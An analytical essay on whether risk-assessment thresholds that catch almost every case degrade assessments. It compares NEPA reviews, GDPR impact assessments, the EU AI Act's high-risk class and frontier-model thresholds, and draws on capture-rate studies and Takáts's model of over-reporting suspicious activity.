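# What happens when a risk assessment threshold is met by almost everything

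## How a threshold leads to an assessment

A risk assessment threshold is a condition in a law or policy that requires a detailed study of any case that meets it. Thresholds exist because detailed study is expensive and many cases are harmless. Hardly anyone expects an American agency to write a long report on the consequences of drilling a few test bores for soil samples beside a railway, but almost everyone would insist on one before the agency licensed a large dam.

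European data protection law, the EU's AI Act and the rules for the largest AI models also contain thresholds. A common complaint is that so many cases meet them that writers fill the assessments with stock text and the people who should read them stop reading. This complaint combines the claim that the threshold catches almost everything with the claim that catching almost everything makes the assessments worse. The evidence for the two claims differs, and either could be true alone. Assessments might be careful even when every case meets the threshold, or poor when only a handful do.

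### From screening to decision

The regimes differ in subject and legal force, but they follow the same four steps. Someone screens a case against the threshold. If the case meets it, someone writes a full assessment, and someone else reviews it. Then whoever is in charge approves the plan, changes it or drops it.

Screening is meant to save effort. Every case goes through it, so it has to be quick and relies on rough signs of risk, such as the type of project or the kind of data. The full assessment is slower. It is meant to make the people behind a plan find out what could go wrong while they can still change the plan, and record their reasoning where others can check it. During review, an authority, a court or a member of the public may spot a mistake, and writers who expect a competent reader have a reason to take care from the start. These steps all serve the final decision, although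 in most of these regimes the assessment informs that decision without dictating it.

A reader of a bad assessment usually cannot tell from the text which step failed. The threshold may have required an assessment of a case with nothing to discuss, or the writer may have taken little care, knowing that nobody would read the result. Raising the threshold would address only the first problem.

### Four regimes and their triggers

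The oldest of the four is the US National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which President Nixon signed on 1 January 1970. It requires a "detailed statement" on legislative proposals and other "major Federal actions significantly affecting the quality of the human environment" (U.S. House Office of the Legislative Counsel, *National Environmental Policy Act of 1969*, 2025). In 2023, Congress defined a "major Federal action" as one that the agency carrying it out determines is subject to substantial federal control and responsibility (U.S. Code, *The Public Health and Welfare*). The definition excludes, for instance, non-federal projects with minimal federal funding and activities whose effects fall entirely abroad. Congress added no definition of "significantly", so much of the screening depends on an agency's judgement.

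That judgement sorts actions into three levels of review. Under the U.S. Code as it stood before December 2026, an agency must issue an environmental impact statement (EIS) if an action has a reasonably foreseeable significant effect. If the action has no such effect, or if the significance is unknown, the agency prepares an environmental assessment (EA), which is limited to 75 pages, compared with 150 for an ordinary EIS. The EA ends either in a "finding of no significant impact" or in a decision that an EIS is necessary, so the EA is partly a long screening. The lightest level is the categorical exclusion (CE), which covers classes of action that normally have no significant effect, such as soil tests for railway projects.

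The Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversees NEPA, told agencies in *Establishing, Revising, Adopting, and Applying Categorical Exclusions* (2026) to look for an applicable categorical exclusion (CE) before starting an environmental assessment or environmental impact statement. A CE covers a class of actions that normally have no significant effect, and the Council takes "normally" to mean "considerably more often than not". Some actions in the class can therefore have significant effects, so agencies have to check each one for "extraordinary circumstances" that make such an effect likely. The Congressional Research Service, in *Legislative Categorical Exclusions Under the National Environmental Policy Act* (2025), accordingly treats CEs as part of the NEPA process, not as exemptions from it.

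The agency in charge writes the EIS or EA, or lets the project's sponsor draft it under supervision. If the sponsor drafts it, the agency must still evaluate the draft independently and take responsibility for the contents. Before producing an EIS, the agency must consult other federal agencies with legal authority or special expertise and obtain their comments. The EIS and the comments then go to the president, the Council and the public, and NEPA gives outsiders more to read than the other three regimes do.

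President Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act on 3 December 2026. CBS News, in *What to know about the bipartisan permitting reform law* (2026), described it as the biggest overhaul of energy and infrastructure permitting in decades. Challengers now have 150 days to sue, only people who commented on a review can do so, and a court that finds a flaw can only send the review back for correction, according to Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026). Agencies have until 1 June 2027 to rewrite their procedures. A substitute text of the bill, the U.S. Senate's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (2026), defines the product of a NEPA review as an "informational document" and adds that nothing in the Act mandates a particular outcome. Existing research on NEPA documents concerns the older rules and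 is best read with the older wording in mind.

In *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026*, a memo against the bill as introduced, Bookbinder (2026) argued that if no court can cancel a permit over a bad review, agencies have every incentive to put minimal effort into the review. Bookbinder conceded that the change is smaller than it looks, because courts had already grown reluctant to cancel permits, since an agency that redoes its analysis will probably reach the same result. The claim about incentives is an opponent's prediction, and no measurements yet support it, but it offers a reason why assessments might be poor regardless of how many cases meet the threshold.

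In the EU, Article 35 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data, to carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before any processing that is "likely to result in a high risk to the rights and freedoms of natural ...". The article lists some cases that always qualify, including large-scale use of health data and large-scale systematic monitoring of public places, and national data protection authorities publish lists of others. In the DPIA, the controller must describe the processing, judge whether it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks and set out measures to address them, taking advice from its data protection officer if it has one. Few outsiders see the result, because the GDPR does not generally require controllers to publish DPIAs, and a controller has to consult the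 authority before processing only if a high risk would remain despite its safeguards.

The EU's AI Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk, from banned practices down to minimal risk. The European Commission writes on its page *AI Act* that most AI systems pose limited to no risk, so the high-risk class was plainly not meant to cover everything. Under Article 6, a system can enter that class because of the product it belongs to, as with software that controls a surgical robot, or because its intended use is listed in Annex III, which includes recruitment, exam scoring and credit scoring. As DLA Piper explained in *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026), Article 6(3) lets a provider argue that a listed system is not high-risk because it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, or meets one of two similar conditions, and does not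 materially influence decisions about people. Software that puts CVs into a standard format may qualify for this exception, but software that ranks the applicants will typically count as high-risk, and a listed system that profiles individuals always does.

The provider (the company that develops the system or puts its name on it) will have to manage the risks, write the technical documentation and, for most Annex III uses, check its own compliance. Public bodies and some private firms that use such systems will have to assess the effects on fundamental rights. Market surveillance authorities can demand the documentation. The public can see much less, mainly an entry in an EU database.

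The newest thresholds apply to frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Some are based on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train the model. Under a separate part of the AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose "systemic risk", and its provider must evaluate it and reduce the risks. California's 2025 Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act uses a threshold of 10^26. Compute appeals to lawmakers because a developer can estimate it before training starts, but it is only a proxy for what the finished model can do, which is their main concern.

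Capability thresholds, which AI companies write into their own safety frameworks, address that worry directly. In the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, a model reaches the "High" level in biology if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. The company has to test the model to find out, so the screening can take longer than the full assessment in some other regimes. A model that reaches the level needs stronger safeguards as well as a document. The developer writes the assessment under both kinds of threshold. Its own staff and leadership read the complete version, and the EU's AI Office receives reports on models that the AI Act covers. The public sees what the company releases, which in California includes summaries that the law requires of the largest developers.

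### A capture rate needs a population

The capture rate of a threshold is the number of cases that meet it divided by the number of cases tested against it. A near-universal threshold has a capture rate close to 100%. Whether a threshold is near-universal therefore depends on which cases are included in the denominator.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers train a million AI models in a year, and that only the 20 frontier models among them use more than 10^25 operations each. A compute threshold set at 10^25 operations has a capture rate of 100% among frontier models and 0.002% among all AI models. A critic could cite the first figure to argue that the rule fails to discriminate, while a defender could cite the second to argue that it is narrow. The 100% is also unsurprising, since frontier models are largely the ones that took the most computing power to train.

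NEPA has the same ambiguity. The Council on Environmental Quality estimates that categorical exclusions make up over 95% of NEPA analyses, a figure the Congressional Research Service repeats. Only a small share of the actions agencies review therefore meet the threshold for an environmental impact statement, though nearly all large new dams might meet it.

Often nobody can calculate a threshold's capture rate, because the total number of cases screened is unknown. Screening leaves fewer records than assessment, and an archive of finished DPIAs, however large, omits the processing that controllers screened out. The AI Act will improve on this somewhat. A provider that relies on Article 6(3) must record its reasoning and register the system, as DLA Piper noted, so it should be possible to count at least the systems that left the high-risk class by that route.

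If nearly every case in the population is dangerous, nearly every case should meet the threshold, so a capture rate near 100% does not by itself show that the threshold is badly drawn.

### What it would mean for assessments to get worse

The usual criticism of assessments under a near-universal threshold is that they are boilerplate, meaning text that would read the same for a different case and so gives the reader no information about this one. One way to test a sentence such as "the operator will apply appropriate security measures" is to move it from an assessment of a hospital's patient database to one of a supermarket's loyalty scheme. If it still fits, it was not informative about either. Researchers can apply a similar test to many documents by measuring how much wording they share. Shared wording is not always a fault, because two wind farms on the same stretch of coast may threaten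 the same birds.

Assessments can degrade in ways other than losing specific text. The analysis may get weaker, with fewer real alternatives or less evidence for each conclusion. Expert readers can score documents for this, but they may reward a document for having the right headings. Predictions may also get worse. Comparing them with what happened after a project was built is one of the most convincing tests, but it requires someone to have kept measuring, and it works badly for unlikely disasters.

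Finally, the assessment may stop affecting the decision. This loss matters most and is the hardest to observe. For example, a developer might move a planned road away from a wetland before the assessment begins, to avoid trouble later. The developer has responded to the threshold, but the finished document will record no change of plan. Someone who compared only the plans before and after the assessment would conclude that it achieved nothing.

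These measures can change independently. A paragraph can be accurate even if it was copied, or wrong even if it is new and detailed, and a minister can ignore an excellent report. A study that finds more boilerplate therefore does not by itself show that decisions are worse.

A large number of poor assessments does not show that the threshold caused the poor quality, which may have existed before it. Testing whether the capture rate is responsible requires comparing similar assessments before and after a threshold widened, or under wide and narrow thresholds at the same time, while the quality of review stays roughly constant. The most plausible mechanism is limited review capacity, meaning the time and expertise available for checking. If the number of assessments grows but review capacity does not, each document gets less attention and writers learn that less careful work will be accepted.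 But volume could also improve quality. A team that writes forty assessments a year may become better at it than a team that writes one, and a decent template can leave it more time for whatever is unusual about the case.

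## How much the main thresholds catch, and why

NEPA requires US federal agencies to screen a very broad range of actions, but few energy projects meet its threshold for a full environmental assessment. *NEPA by the Numbers* (Zapatka and Landau, 2026) examined 31,508 NEPA reviews of energy-related actions for the Clean Air Task Force, a non-profit that campaigns for zero-emission energy. Agencies used a categorical exclusion in 91% of them and an environmental assessment or environmental impact statement in the other 9%.

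The 91% figure mostly describes two agencies, the Department of Energy and the Bureau of Land Management, which led 30,745 of the 31,508 reviews, or about 98%. It comes from a collection of more than 120,000 NEPA documents, most dated between 2000 and 2025, that a US government laboratory put into machine-readable form. The collection has impact statements from across the government, but its records of the two lighter levels of review are close to complete only for those two agencies. The Department of Energy used exclusions in 96% of its reviews and the Bureau in 87%. Coverage is thin for the Army Corps of Engineers, which deals with wetlands and waterways, and for the Forest Service, and their rates could differ. The Council on Environmental Quality's estimate for all federal agencies is also high, at over 95%.

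A count of reviews also gives minor actions the same weight as a power station, and many exclusions cover office tasks, research grants or small changes to something already built. Zapatka and Landau found that solar projects with more generating capacity tended to go through the heavier levels of review, as the 200-megawatt Arrow Canyon project in Nevada did, so the capture rate among very large projects must be well above 9%. But counting projects instead of reviews still does not support the complaint. Earlier research that they cite found that under 5% of wind and solar projects built between 2010 and 2021 needed an impact statement. Many projects never reach the screening, because about 95% of American solar capacity stands on private land, where there is usually no federal decision to review.

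A low capture rate does not prove that screening is good either. An agency in a hurry may use an exclusion for an action that does not fit it, and the count would be the same as if the action did fit.

### The AI Act's high-risk class

Nobody can yet count the high-risk systems on the EU market, because the duties for the uses listed in Annex III don't start until 2 December 2027. The available figures come from people who read descriptions of AI systems and decided which risk category each would fall into. In the impact assessment for its 2021 proposal, the Commission estimated that 5% to 15% of all AI applications would be high-risk.

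The German initiative appliedAI, which promotes the use of AI in industry, tested the draft rules on 106 business systems in *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023). The systems came from a public library, roughly ten for each of ten company departments. appliedAI judged 18% of them high-risk and 42% low-risk, thought one system might be banned, and could not classify the other 40%. The high-risk share was therefore between 18% and 58%, depending on how regulators would read the unclear cases. appliedAI gathered from discussions with the EU institutions that most of these cases could end up in the lower class, which would put the share near the bottom of that range.

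The high-risk share also varied sharply between departments. Nine of the ten human resources systems were high-risk and the tenth was unclear, while 13 of the 14 marketing systems were low-risk. For a company that sells recruitment software, nearly every system meets the threshold. The sample included about the same number of systems for each department, regardless of what companies actually use, so the overall 18% partly reflects how appliedAI built the library.

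A larger study in 2026, the appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, used the final text of the Act. It covered 2,451 uses of AI collected from the websites of 628 German startups. Five language models voted on the class of each use, and two human reviewers checked the results. The reviewers could not settle on a class for 69 of the firms. They classed 25.4% of the other 559 as high-risk, 26.3% as subject only to transparency duties, and 48.3% as low-risk. The Institute concluded that the high-risk share "significantly exceeds" the Commission's assumption.

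That conclusion rests on comparing two different measures. The Commission estimated a share of applications, whereas the Institute counted each firm once, under its riskiest use. A startup with three harmless products and one that screens job applicants was counted as high-risk. The firms had about four uses each on average. If each of the 142 high-risk firms had only one high-risk use, high-risk uses would make up about 6% of the 2,451, which is within the Commission's range. If those firms had the average number of uses and all of them were high-risk, the share would be about 23%. The published totals are consistent with both figures, but the true share is presumably somewhere between them, since a firm that sells one recruitment tool often sells another.

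Other choices also affected the figure. The reviewers ignored the Article 6(3) exemption for minor tasks because the Commission had not yet explained how to apply it, which can only have raised the count. Leaving out the 69 uncertain firms could have moved the figure either way. With them included, the high-risk share of firms would lie between 23% and 34%. The study also covered only young companies with AI at their core, and the share would probably differ among, say, the AI tools that an established manufacturer buys. The study is good evidence that about a quarter of such startups would have to deal with the high-risk rules for at least one product, but it does not show that the Commission underestimated the share of applications that are high-risk.

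None of these figures is close to 100%. Even on the least favourable reading of the 2023 sample, two in five systems fall outside the high-risk class.

### Data protection assessments for AI

The complaint is on firmer ground with data protection impact assessments. The GDPR's phrase "likely to result in a high risk" gives a controller little to go on, so in 2017 the EU's data protection authorities, then meeting as the Article 29 Working Party, published guidelines which, as the law firm Fieldfisher explains, define nine criteria that point to a likely high risk:

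- evaluation or scoring of people, including profiling and prediction
- automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects
- systematic monitoring
- sensitive data, or data of a highly personal nature
- processing on a large scale
- matching or combining datasets
- data about vulnerable people, a group that includes employees because of their employer's power over them
- innovative use of technology, or new technological or organisational solutions
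- processing that in itself prevents people from exercising a right or from using a service or contract

In most cases, processing that meets two of the nine criteria needs a data protection impact assessment (DPIA). One can be enough if the risk is serious. A controller whose processing meets two may still decide that the risk is low, but should record its reasons.

"Any two of nine" is an easier test to meet than it may sound. If, for illustration, each criterion applied to a quarter of all processing, independently of the others, 70% of cases would meet at least two. If every case also involved AI, and AI always counted as innovative technology, one criterion would already be met, any one of the other eight would be enough, and the share would rise to 90%. Real criteria overlap, so the true numbers will differ, but a test made of individually moderate conditions can catch nearly everything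 in a field where one of them is always met.

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), takes much the same view. In October 2019 it wrote that using AI to process personal data would "usually" meet the legal requirement for a DPIA, in a post that Wired-Gov republished as *Data Protection Impact Assessments and AI*. Its wording is firmer in *What are the accountability and governance implications of AI?*, guidance last updated in 2023 and still in place in mid-2026, which says AI will trigger the requirement "in the vast majority of cases". The ICO acknowledges that some uses of AI carry no high risk and tells organisations to judge case by case, but an organisation that decides against a DPIA must still document that decision.

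This is a regulator's reading of the law, and it covers only AI that processes personal data. No one seems to have measured the capture rate. The reading also doesn't show how many organisations complete the DPIAs they owe. Still, the regulator enforces the threshold and expects the vast majority of this population to meet it, so "near-universal" is a fair description here.

### One company, three systems

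An example makes the difference between the two European tests easier to see. A national retailer with two million customers wants to introduce a chatbot for customer questions, a tool that ranks job applicants' CVs and a delivery route planner.

The chatbot looks up customers' names and purchases to answer questions about orders and refunds. It uses new technology and processes data on a large scale, so it meets two of the nine criteria and the retailer should expect to write a DPIA. A village bookshop with the same chatbot and 300 customers would meet only one, and might reasonably record why it did not write a DPIA. Annex III of the AI Act does not list customer service, so an ordinary customer service chatbot falls into the transparency class and its users must be told that they are talking to a machine. That could change if the chatbot also assessed whether a customer could afford to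 buy a sofa on credit, because Annex III lists evaluating creditworthiness.

The CV-ranking tool clearly needs a DPIA. It scores people, its scores can keep them from getting a job, and it uses a new technology. Whether it also makes "automated decisions" depends on how closely recruiters look at applications that it ranks low, but the tool meets two criteria either way. It is just as clearly high-risk under the AI Act. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) classifies a tool that scores and ranks candidates as high-risk even if recruiters are free to override it, because its ranking is a main input to their decision. The Article 6(3) exemption is also unavailable if the tool profiles applicants, as a ranking based on their skills and work history generally will.

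The route planner is the least obvious of the three, because most people would think of it as a system about parcels. It sorts parcels by address and tracks the vans to reroute them when traffic builds up. Tracking a van means tracking its driver, so the planner systematically monitors employees, whom the authorities treat as vulnerable. Those two criteria mean the retailer should write a DPIA, even without counting the scale of the address data or the novelty of the software.

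The planner would probably not be high-risk under the AI Act. The European Commission considers that a system which assigns work by distance from a delivery address should generally not count as high-risk, because distance is a neutral fact about the job, not a trait of the worker. But the planner would be high-risk if it allocated work based on drivers' behaviour, for example by giving better routes to those who rarely turn down a shift, because the Act lists that as a high-risk use. Rating drivers on deliveries per hour would also make it high-risk, because that counts as evaluating performance. A software update could therefore make the planner high-risk without changing anything that customers see.

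| System | DPIA criteria met | DPIA needed? | Class under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer-service chatbot | New technology, large scale | Yes, for a large retailer | Transparency duties only |
| CV-ranking tool | Scoring, new technology, probably significant automated decisions | Yes | High-risk |
| Route planner using distance and traffic | Systematic monitoring, vulnerable people, large scale | Yes, if it follows the drivers | Probably not high-risk |
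| The same planner, rating drivers | The same, plus scoring | Yes | High-risk |

Under the retailer's original plans, all three systems meet the DPIA threshold and one meets the AI Act's high-risk threshold. Three invented examples can't establish how often systems meet each threshold, but they show why the counts differ. The DPIA criteria describe features that many systems share, such as scale and novelty. Annex III lists particular purposes, so a system with any other purpose is not covered, however large or new it is.

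### What pushes capture rates up

When the wording of a threshold is vague, the people who screen cases have to guess. In the 2023 sample, unclear wording affected 40% of the systems, more than twice the share that was definitely high-risk. For example, software that predicts when a machine will need repair often sits outside the machine, so it was unclear whether it counted as a "safety component". In other cases, appliedAI could not tell whether the European or the national definition of "critical infrastructure" applied.

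In *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2025) studied how people in industry deal with this problem. They built a web tool that turned the final text of the AI Act into a series of questions, and recruited 78 employees of a company with more than 100,000 staff. Eleven classified an AI system from their own work while the researchers watched. The other 67 used the tool alone, and it recorded where they spent their time and which help pages they opened.

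Of those 67, 21 reported difficulty with particular questions. Nine named the question of whether another EU law requires an outside body to check the product. An engineer can answer that with confidence only by knowing the scope of some 20 separate laws. Half of the observed employees who answered a follow-up survey felt confident using the tool without help. Several people in the observed group also misread the questions about banned practices, which were about the system's purpose. They considered how somebody might misuse the system instead, and this often led them to the wrong class.

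Judging a system by its worst conceivable misuse makes almost anything look dangerous, so that mistake tends to raise capture rates. But Schnitzer and colleagues did not report how often participants classified systems correctly, or whether their errors tended to overstate or understate risk. The study is therefore good evidence that non-lawyers find the Act hard to apply, but only weak evidence that they over-classify. It may also be slightly out of date, because the researchers finished collecting data before February 2025, when the Commission began to publish guidance on the Act's terms. Participants opened definitions and worked examples more than any other help, and the Commission's later drafts contain many of both.

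The appliedAI Institute for Europe measured the direction of errors made by software. The five language models labelled 49 firms high-risk that the human reviewers considered low-risk, and made no errors in the opposite direction. Without the reviewers, the high-risk share would have been 35% instead of 25%. The software overused the high-risk label even though it resolved ties between the models in favour of the lower class. The reviewers saw the models' answers before giving their own, so they may have accepted some errors, but a company that used similar software to screen its products could expect many false alarms.

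Penalties give people another reason to be cautious. A controller that wrongly skips a DPIA risks a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, while one that writes an unnecessary DPIA loses some staff time. A company that only wants to keep its costs down will write a DPIA whenever *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, where *p* is the chance that the law requires it, *L* is the expected loss from wrongly skipping it (allowing for the odds of getting caught), and *C* is the cost of writing it. If, for illustration, *C* is €5,000 and *L* is €50,000, the company will write one whenever it sees more than a 10% chance that the law requires it. Many of the resulting assessments would concern cases that never met the threshold.

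The same reasoning gives a different answer when compliance is expensive. The appliedAI Institute for Europe quotes an estimate, made for the Commission in 2021, that a company with 50 employees would spend €216,000 to €319,000 in the first year to bring a single high-risk product into line with the AI Act. Even with an expected loss of €300,000, a company at the bottom of that range would accept the high-risk label only if it thought the chance that the label applied was above 72%. At the top of the range, accepting the label would cost more than the expected loss even if the label certainly applied. This casts doubt on appliedAI's 2023 assumption that firms will choose the high-risk class when they are unsure. The same report says companies were already reluctant to use AI where it might turn out to be high-risk. Systems that are never built for this reason are missing from both the numerator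 and the denominator of the capture rate, so the rate can't be used to detect them.

The time a review takes may also help explain the NEPA figures. A categorical exclusion takes days or weeks. Among the clean-energy reviews with usable dates, Zapatka and Landau found a median of 421 days for an ordinary environmental assessment and 1,087 days for an ordinary impact statement. An agency therefore has a strong reason to look for an exclusion first. If this explanation is right, a threshold is most likely to catch almost everything when the assessment is quick enough to do just in case, and those assessments probably also get the least effort. This is a conjecture from three regimes that differ in many other ways, and nobody has tested it directly.

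Capture rates can also rise over time because triggers are easier to add to a list than to remove. Someone proposing an addition can usually point to a recent harm, while removing a trigger means promising that no harm will follow. The AI Act's procedure partly reflects this difficulty. The Commission can change Annex III only by a formal legal act, and before deleting a use it must find that the use no longer poses a significant risk and that the deletion would not lower the overall level of protection. The Act's main duties do not yet apply, so it is too early to know how the list will develop.

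The DPIA criteria have been in use for longer. National regulators have added their own triggers, and Fieldfisher mentions data matching and the targeting of children among those the ICO recognises. Nobody has narrowed the criterion for innovative technology, which has no date on which a technology stops being new. It made sense to treat AI as new in 2019, and the ICO still lists new technology among the reasons AI needs a DPIA. A threshold can also catch more without any change to its text, as happens when ordinary AI models grow past a fixed amount of training compute.

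NEPA's lists of categorical exclusions have the opposite effect because they exempt actions from detailed review. The same reluctance to delete entries leaves more and more actions exempt, and the share that needs a full assessment tends to fall.

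## What a risk flag is worth when almost every case carries it

Screening ends in a yes or a no, and a yes flags the case as one that a screener thought needed a full assessment. If most cases meet the threshold, as seems to happen with AI under the DPIA criteria, a reviewer learns less from the flag. Whether that matters depends on what other information the reviewer has.

### The information in a yes or a no

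Information theorists measure the information in a message by how hard it was to predict. For a yes/no flag the usual measure is entropy, the average amount that someone learns from finding out which answer a case got. If *p* is the capture rate, the entropy in bits is

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

A flag on half of all cases is as unpredictable as a coin toss and has an entropy of 1 bit, the maximum. The entropy is 0.72 bits when 20% of cases are flagged, 0.29 at 95% and 0.08 at 99%. When every case is flagged, the entropy is zero because the result is known beforehand.

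These figures are averages over cases with and without the flag. At a capture rate of 95%, learning that a case met the threshold provides only 0.07 bits of information, while learning that it did not provides 4.3. If screeners release cases only for good reasons, reviewers can skip the released cases, but those are just one in twenty.

The entropy of a flag depends only on the share of cases that carry it, not on how dangerous those cases are. It is 0.29 bits whether the threshold captures 5% of cases or 95%, and it would be the same if officials drew the 5% by lottery. Entropy is the upper limit on what a reviewer can learn from the flag about how dangerous a case is. How close the flag comes to that limit depends on how well the threshold picks out the dangerous cases.

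The full assessment can be informative even when the flag is not. If a hospital tests the blood of every patient it admits, doctors learn nothing from the fact that a patient was tested, but they learn a lot from the results. A mandatory assessment can be just as useful if its contents differ from case to case, but boilerplate is as uninformative as the flag.

When almost every document meets the risk threshold, reviewers lose a way of choosing which documents to read. This doesn't matter if they have time to read everything properly.

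### Dividing a reviewer's time

Suppose a regulator receives 1,000 projects a year, of which 50 are dangerous. A narrow threshold would flag 200 projects, including 45 of the dangerous ones. A broad threshold would flag 950, including all 50. A project picked at random has a 5% chance of being dangerous. That chance rises to 22.5% for a project with the narrow flag, but only to 5.3% for one with the broad flag. On average, the narrow flag reduces uncertainty about whether a project is dangerous by 0.089 bits, and the broad flag reduces it by 0.004 bits.

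The regulator has 2,000 hours for reviews, roughly one person's working year. A reviewer who spends *h* hours on a dangerous project spots the danger with probability 1 − e^(−*h*/5), which is 63% after five hours and 86% after ten. Each extra hour on a project helps less than the one before, so a reviewer who cannot tell the projects apart does best by spending the same amount of time on each flagged project.

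Under the narrow threshold, each flagged project gets ten hours of review, and the reviewer finds 86% of the 45 dangerous projects flagged, or about 39. The broad threshold flags all 50 dangerous projects, but each flagged project gets only 2.1 hours, and the reviewer finds 34% of the dangerous ones, or about 17, and misses the other 33.

| Hours available | Dangerous projects found, narrow threshold | Dangerous projects found, broad threshold |
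|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 28 | 9 |
| 2,000 | 39 | 17 |
| 5,000 | 45 | 33 |
| 10,900 | 45 | 45 |
| 20,000 | 45 | 49 |

The broad threshold matches the narrow one at roughly 10,900 hours of review, the work of between five and six full-time reviewers. With more hours than that, the broad threshold does better, because reviewers using the narrow one never see the five dangerous projects it excluded.

The numbers are invented, and the result depends on some more than others. The narrow threshold does not have to be especially accurate. With 2,000 hours, it could include as few as 20 of the 50 dangerous projects and still match the broad one. Review speed matters a great deal. If reviewers could spot dangers ten times faster, the break-even point would fall to about 1,090 hours and the broad threshold would be clearly better.

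The example also treats all dangers as equally bad. Suppose the five projects that the narrow threshold misses are the worst of the 50, perhaps because they are a new kind that nobody thought to list. With 2,000 hours available, the broad threshold would prevent more harm than the narrow one only if those five were, on average, more than about 14 times as harmful as the others. That is unlikely for ordinary building projects, but plausible for a technology where one accident could do more harm than all the others combined.

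The example also leaves out the cost of writing 750 extra assessments, which counts against the broad threshold. It assumes that the number of dangerous projects stays at 50 whatever the rule, but some developers may make a project safer to escape a threshold, which would count in favor of the broad one.

A quick first sort changes the result more than any of this. Suppose the reviewer spends 15 minutes on each of the 950 files and picks the 200 that look worst for full review. That takes about 240 hours and leaves 8.8 hours for each of the 200. If the sort is as accurate as the narrow threshold and keeps 45 of the dangerous projects, the reviewer finds about 37 of them, almost as many as under the narrow threshold. If it keeps 47, the broad threshold does as well as the narrow one. Keeping 47 is plausible, because the reviewer can sort using the full assessments, while a screener has only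 rough signs of risk.

But the sort works only if the assessments reflect how dangerous each project is. A reviewer who spends fifteen minutes on a boilerplate document can't tell whether the project is dangerous, so the 200 files selected would be no better than a random pick, which would include only about nine dangerous projects. In this example, a broad threshold does a lot of harm unless the assessments are specific.

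### Takáts's model of crying wolf

The example leaves out the interests of the people who raise the flags. A company that fears a fine may write a DPIA just in case, as the comparison of expected losses and writing costs showed, and it has no reason to care that its document makes everyone else's harder to find. The economist Előd Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, worked out what happens when many people with such incentives report to one reader.

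American banks must send a suspicious activity report (SAR) to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury, when they suspect that a customer is laundering money. The rules deliberately leave "suspicious" vague so that launderers cannot learn how to avoid being reported. A bank that fails to report can face a large penalty, and AmSouth Bank paid $50 million. Banks face no penalty for reporting an innocent customer, and one reported Bob Dole, the former presidential candidate.

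In the model, a transaction is money laundering with probability *α*. A bank that spends *m* on monitoring it gets a high or low signal of suspicion, which is right with probability *δ*. The bank can then file a report at cost *c*. The government sees only whether a report exists, and investigates harder where laundering is more likely. If it uncovers laundering that the bank did not report, it fines the bank *F*.

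Consider a transaction with a low signal. The chance that it is laundering anyway is

*β*₀ = *α*(1 − *δ*) / (*α* + *δ* − 2*αδ*)

If the government uncovers the truth about an unreported transaction with probability *I*₀, the bank expects to lose *β*₀*I*₀*F* by keeping quiet. It will therefore report even this unsuspicious transaction once the fine exceeds

*F*\*\* = *c* / (*β*₀*I*₀)

The minimum useful fine is *F*\* = (*p*₁*c* + *m*) / (*αδI*₀), where *p*₁ is the share of transactions with a high signal. Below this minimum, the bank saves money by not monitoring. Reports are informative only when the fine lies between *F*\* and *F*\*\*.

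In an invented example, 1% of transactions are laundering and the signal is right 90% of the time. Monitoring costs $5, a report costs $100, and the government uncovers the truth about 1% of unreported transactions. With any fine between about $176,000 and $8.9 million, the bank reports only the 10.8% of transactions that have a high signal. One in 12 of these is laundering, compared with one in 892 of the rest. The government concentrates on the reported transactions, uncovers the truth about 74% of them, and catches 67% of all laundering.

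Above $8.9 million the bank reports everything. The government can no longer tell suspicious transactions from ordinary ones, so it treats them all alike and catches 9% of the laundering. It successfully investigates about 9% of all transactions in both situations, but it knows where to look in only one of them. Takáts proved that the government then catches exactly as much as it would if banks reported nothing, and that society is worse off because the banks have paid for the monitoring and paperwork.

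Takáts concluded from this that governments should lower fines that are too high and might charge banks a fee for each report, because every report makes the others less useful. Fines should also fall when laundering becomes more harmful. A government that takes the crime more seriously investigates more, so a bank that fails to report is more likely to be caught, and the same fine is a stronger deterrent. Anything that makes reports cheaper to produce, such as better software, makes over-reporting more likely.

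The GDPR's incentives are lopsided in the same way, but a DPIA takes more work than a SAR, which FinCEN estimated takes a compliance officer between half an hour and three hours. By Takáts's reasoning, the extra work should restrain over-reporting.

The model's weakest assumption is that the government sees only whether a report exists. Takáts defended this by arguing that a bank cannot fit everything it knows into a short form. That is true, but a real SAR has names, amounts and a written account of what looked wrong, and investigators can sort by them. The complete loss of information in the model therefore applies only to the flag, and we would need evidence to know how much the reports themselves lose.

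### Reporting volumes and follow-up

Financial firms filed 4.8 million SARs in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, up from 4.3 million three years earlier, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Takáts's series ended in 2004 with fewer than 700,000. Part of the growth since then came from requiring casinos, money transmitters and other businesses to file. But filings by banks and credit unions also grew, rising 7.66% in calendar year 2025 to 2.193 million, according to Forvis Mazars's *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026). Some sources give a lower total of 4.1 million for all filers that calendar year because they leave out follow-up reports on continuing activity, which Thomson Reuters puts at roughly 15% of filings.

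American banks handle many billions of payments a year, so even 4.8 million reports cover only a tiny fraction of them. Banks are therefore far from the extreme case in the model, and the figures can only help show whether reports lose value as they multiply.

Takáts thought they did. Banks' filings grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000 and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004, while fines rose steeply. Federal prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then declined. The pattern fits the model, but the data cover one country for less than a decade. Takáts also counted only cases in which laundering was the most serious offence, so his figures would leave out a drug trafficking conviction that a bank's report had helped to secure.

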